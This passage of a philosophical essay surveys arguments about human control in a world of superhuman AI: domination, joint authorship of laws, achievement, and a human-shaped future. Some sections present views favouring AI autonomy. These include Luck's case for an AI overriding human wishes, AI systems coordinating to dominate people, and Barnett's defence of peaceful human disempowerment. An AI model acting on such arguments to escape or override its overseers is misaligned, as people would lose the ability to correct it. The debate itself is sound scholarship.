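Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to machines much more intelligent than people. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Most researchers who worry about this try to make sure that the machines will be kind. Sparrow replies that a pet is still a pet however well it is treated. A friendly machine that never harmed anyone would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it changed its mind.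 People would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into such a capable machine.

The argument does not require people to own most of the world's resources. Pettit asks only that people be protected in their basic liberties, such as speech, movement and the choice of occupation. The protection is sufficient when people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if some own yachts and others don't. By this standard, people with 0.01% of all resources could be free if they had enough to exercise their liberties and nobody could easily take those liberties away. The equipment switches that Trammell and Ho describe would help, because Pettit's definition depends on how difficult or dangerous it would be for a powerful party to interfere.

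Pettit accepts that governments have great power over people, but he wants citizens to share control of them equally, through elections, courts, protests and a constitution. His test is whether people who lose a decision can put it down to bad luck. If the government builds a prison near your house, you should have good reason to believe that it did not choose the site out of dislike for you. An impartial AI government could easily pass that part of the test, and a constitution could even force it to treat like cases alike. But unless citizens could change its decisions, they would still live under laws that it chose at its own discretion.

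### Objections to the argument from domination

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit gives too much weight to what could happen. Your neighbours could all gang up on you tomorrow, so if the mere possibility were enough for domination, everybody would dominate everybody. Pettit answers in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a group has to exist before it can dominate anyone. Racist customers in a café dominate a visitor if each of them knows that the others would back up an insult. If none of them knows this, they don't yet dominate the visitor, though they might come to.

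If there are many AI systems and none could overpower people alone, then on Pettit's account they would not dominate anyone until they knew that they could count on one another. This is not very reassuring, since systems that communicate quickly might find that out within hours.

Kolodny instead thinks the slave's main complaint is that another person ranks above them. Pettit uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* to show how his view differs from Kolodny's. Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would disappear if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted his power, but Pettit thinks she would still depend on his goodwill, so the law would have to change.

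Kolodny also holds that only individual human beings can rank above others in this way, so people can be inferior to a state's officials but not to the state itself. On his view, people's complaint about their inferior position would therefore weaken as machines replaced officials, and might vanish in a fully automated state. Some readers may find this comforting, since obeying a machine need not be humiliating. Others will conclude that inferiority was never the whole complaint. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he considers it less serious.

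Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who points out that slavery is wrong for so many reasons that its wrongness gives little support to any one theory. This is a problem for the thought experiment of the kindly master. Real masters were rarely kind for long and could legally sell slaves as property, and people who feel uneasy about the kindly master may be reacting to those facts. Testing Pettit's theory would require imagining a master who will certainly never interfere, and it is hard to say how much would then be left to object to.

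In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) applies Sparrow's argument to God. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, could interfere in anybody's life, and nobody could overthrow him. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist. Most believers hope that he does, so Luck suggests that they should reject part of the argument. A believer could answer that God is good by definition, while people would have to judge from the outside whether a machine was good.

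Luck's other example is harder to answer. Wealth corrupts humanity, which then plans to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI that cannot act against human wishes lets this happen, while one that can do so stops the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but that future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something can still stop them for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over children, and Luck cites Anca Gheaus's argument that removing it altogether would harm children more than keeping it.

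This shows that control by bad people can be worse than no control, but not that losing control is harmless. Luck accepts that the second future contains less freedom and thinks the loss is worth it. Human institutions can also sometimes restrain bad people without a master whom nobody can remove. For example, police officers who stop violent people are themselves subject to the courts.

Luck compares building superhuman AI to boarding a plane. People board planes, although some crash, because most arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds. If Sparrow is right that even friendly AI would be a disaster, making AI friendlier cannot justify building it, whereas if Luck is right, whether to build it depends on the odds and on the character of the AI.

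Good character may not be enough either. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that some traits people admire in one another would make a very powerful AI more autonomous and better able to control people. These traits include self-confidence, the pursuit of excellence, and a readiness to demand good reasons from anyone who interferes. Such an AI might mean people no harm, but their flourishing would no longer be entirely up to them.

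### Writing the laws together

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Adam Lovett and Zuehl argue that the absence of a master is not enough. They imagine an algorithm, written by a trustworthy god, that takes in the state of society and produces perfectly just laws. They admit that a society as unjust as today's would have strong reasons to replace its legislature with this algorithm, but they think the society would lose something by doing so.

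The other theories have trouble explaining what citizens would lose if an algorithm governed them. Everyone would be equally powerless, so nobody would rank above anyone else. The algorithm has no will of its own, so it arguably cannot coerce anybody. Lovett and Zuehl say that citizens would lose joint authorship of their common life. They start from the idea that authorship of one's own life is good, for instance choosing a partner instead of being assigned one by lottery, and extend it from private to public affairs.

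The obvious objection is that individual citizens don't choose laws the way they choose partners. If every pattern of votes were equally likely, one voter among 100 million would decide a two-way election about once in 12,500 elections, and the chance is far smaller in most real elections. Hardly any individual controls the economy either, so most people may seem to have almost no control to lose.

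Lovett and Zuehl reply that people can be joint authors of something that none of them controls. Two people who agree to paint their house blue, and then do it, are joint authors of its colour. Joint authorship requires that each person wants the two of them to paint the house, has a plan for part of the work that fits with the other's plan, and is ready to do their part if the other does. Jazz players meet these conditions, and thousands of partners in a business can too. A person who votes for the winning candidate contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without that vote.

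This reply works well for laws but less well for the economy. Nobody jointly intends the price of bread or the number of phone shops, which result from millions of separate plans. By Lovett and Zuehl's own conditions, people today jointly author some of the rules of markets, such as minimum wages or bans on certain drugs, but not most of what markets do. So if machines took over production, people would lose much less joint authorship than if machines took over legislation.

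People might also keep their votes but lose their authorship. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a country that elects a right-wing party, which a foreign power would have installed even if the voters had chosen differently. They think this impairs the voters' authorship. An AI government that carried out the public's wishes only when it agreed with them would be like the foreign power. Manipulation would have a similar effect, since Lovett and Zuehl say that people who were manipulated into their convictions are badly placed to be authors of anything.

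Voters could also give up their judgement without being threatened or tricked. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a decision that everyone believes to be superintelligent. It warns that people would defer blindly and might stop seeing themselves as people who can make claims that others have to answer. The paper therefore accepts AI as a tool for finding out what citizens think but rejects binding AI decisions. Deference is not always blind, though. Patients defer to surgeons without losing their self-respect, partly because they can get a second opinion or refuse the operation.

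Lovett and Zuehl's theory explains what might be wrong with the life of a contented heir. Suppose a woman inherits a large company from her parents, and a loyal steward runs it perfectly. She likes everything the steward does and could dismiss him at any time. Pettit would not object, because nobody dominates her. But Lovett and Zuehl argue that a person can like her life without causing it, and they would say the heir is not the author of her company's success.

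She could reply that delegation is also a choice, and that she made the most important decision herself by keeping the steward. This is a reasonable defence if she could tell whether he was doing well, but the owner who understood 5% of an AI manager's decisions could not tell whether the AI was.

Some people who value democracy don't accept the argument from authorship. The philosopher Gosepath considers equal political participation a more plausible basis for democracy than self-government. On that view, the main wrong in an automated state would be that some people had more influence over the machines than others. This complaint would be harder to make if nobody had any influence. Supporters of self-government can point to the benevolent monarch in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, who considers the subjects' interests and lets them argue their case but gives them no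 power over the decision.

### Being needed and achieving things

Someone might care little about government but want their efforts to make a difference. They might argue that a good life includes achieving things that matter, and that an achievement matters only if the result would have been worse, or wouldn't have happened, without their effort. If so, full automation would leave people nothing that matters to achieve.

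The philosopher John Danaher develops this worry in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*. Danaher thinks that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. But he worries that machines would also take over science, moral problems and the other activities through which people's efforts lead to good results. Of the responses he considers, he favours a life devoted largely to games and other pursuits that people design for themselves, where they can still set goals and improve.

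In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom goes further and distinguishes a world in which machines do all the jobs from one in which technology has also made most private effort pointless. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to shop if a machine knew their tastes better than they did. A machine might also look after their children better than they could. Bostrom's remedies include artificial purposes, goals that people adopt because pursuing them is worthwhile. Golfers, for example, try to get the ball into the hole using only a club.

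Golf and mountain climbing show that the second premise is too strong. Someone who climbs a mountain has achieved something, even though a helicopter could have reached the summit in ten minutes. The premise is more plausible for work that other people depend on, such as the surgeon's in the earlier example.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, often comes up in this debate. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. If he was right, a happy life can still lack something people value.

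The experience machine thought experiment supports the idea that achievement matters, but full automation differs from it because people in a fully automated society would still have real friends and climb real mountains. The comparison would fit better if machines gave people the impression of being in charge, for example by letting a board of directors vote on questions that no longer affected the company, so that the directors wrongly felt useful.

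Nozick's example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people's reluctance to plug in may be partly reluctance to change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave, many said they would stay. People who had grown up in an automated world might likewise be reluctant to return to one that needed their work.

The imagined cases do not all lack the same thing:

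| Case | Does somebody else have power over them? | Do they share in the decisions? | Does anybody need them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave with a kindly master | Yes | No | Yes, for their work |
| Well-kept pet | Yes | No | For company |
| Contented heir | Not if she could really dismiss the steward | She could but doesn't | Not for her work |
| Person in the experience machine | Whoever runs the machine | No, but it may feel as if they do | No, but it may feel as if somebody does |

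Being needed is not enough, since masters need their slaves. An heir is less useful than a slave but freer, and few people would advise her to change places with the slave. This suggests being needed matters less than not having a master, though it may still matter a great deal.

### Children and the retired

Another objection is that many people already live well without control over anything important. Children make few decisions, and most retired people are satisfied with their lives, so perhaps everyone could live well without such control.

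Retired people have given up less than the comparison suggests. They have stopped working but kept most of their power to run their own lives, since they can still vote, sell their shares, sue a pension fund and move house. Children do lack that power, but they expect to get it, and most people would think something had gone badly wrong if a healthy person were still living like a ten-year-old at 40.

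Children and retired people show that not every individual needs a share of control. But they live among working adults who belong to the same society and often love them, so their lives don't show whether it would matter if no human had any control. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether control matters because, according to the arguments about domination and authorship, people can lose something important without feeling it. Still, if people lived for centuries in an automated society, knew exactly how it worked and never minded, it would be hard to insist that they had lost something very large.

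### A future shaped by human values

The last argument is about the world after the present generation. People care about some things they will never see, such as whether their language survives or whether anyone still plays Bach in a thousand years. If they have good reason to care, they have reason to want a future that reflects human values, which is more likely if humans shape it.

Human control over resources might be useful only because people would make better decisions than machines, in which case it would lose its value if machines could be trusted to do better. Human control would be valuable in itself if people had a reason to prefer their own values just because they are theirs, much as parents may prefer a home they built with their children to a better one that a stranger chose for them.

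Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, rejects the idea that preventing human disempowerment should be a basic aim. He opposes violent disempowerment, in which machines kill or rob people, but defends peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose most of their relative wealth and influence while keeping their rights and living well alongside AI systems. He thinks people could prosper even as AI systems overtook them, as many aristocrats did when industrialists overtook them.

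His moral argument starts from the principle that it is wrong to treat minds differently because of what they are made of. People let children grow up, become independent and acquire power. If an AI system had a mind as sophisticated as an adult's, with real preferences of its own, he sees no good moral reason to refuse it the same freedom. He compares the usual approach to AI with engineering human children to exist only to serve their parents and altering their brains if they started to want anything else, which most people would find horrifying.

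Barnett objects to the assumption that a future is bad simply because AI systems with their own aims have shaped it. He accepts that caution is sensible, since nobody has much experience of how such systems would behave, and he says they should obey laws against violence like everyone else.

The comparison with children is strong if AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which is a lot to assume. Barnett thinks advanced systems probably will, partly because consciousness seems to be widespread among animals and may come with the abilities that a capable agent needs. If he is wrong, AI systems might build something like Bostrom's society without conscious beings. Perrier's theorem cannot settle whether he is right, because it takes the classification of machines as given.

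Even if AI systems can have moral status, creating one is different from respecting one that already exists. Bales suggests that once AI systems with moral status greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence. If 8 billion people and 8 trillion AI systems had one vote each, people would have about 0.1% of the votes. It doesn't follow that people should want to create that many, just as a country can treat every immigrant as an equal and still decide how many to admit.

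Barnett could answer that people have children without asking existing citizens for permission, although the children will eventually outvote those citizens. But children arrive slowly, and their parents bring them up. If somebody can copy a system a million times in a day, the people around it have no time to pass anything on to the copies.

The other reply is that equal respect protects people as well. If it is wrong to make an AI system live at the mercy of its owner, it is also wrong to make people live at the mercy of AI systems. Barnett's peaceful scenario may meet this requirement, because people would keep their rights, and a minority can be free under good laws. People might also write those laws jointly with AI systems. So Barnett's argument mostly challenges the belief that the future should be a human one, and gives much less support to the claim that people should accept living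 at the mercy of AI systems.

Bad human rulers make it harder to defend the belief that human control always makes the future better. Anyone who holds it would have to prefer a cruel dictator to a fair and gentle machine, and few people would. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from the end of democratic control by people in general. Lovett and Zuehl allow that a morally bad life may be worse if the person chose it, in which case self-government could be regrettable when people use it to do terrible things.

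A defender of human control can accept all this and say that it is one good among several, which a bad enough government can outweigh. The argument is then partly about when to share power with AI systems. People who don't yet know whether these systems are conscious, or what they would do with the galaxy, could share power later, after finding out. If they handed over control first and turned out to be wrong, they might have no way to take it back. Waiting also has a drawback, because if AI systems already had interests that mattered, they would be living under human rule and by human permission in the meantime.
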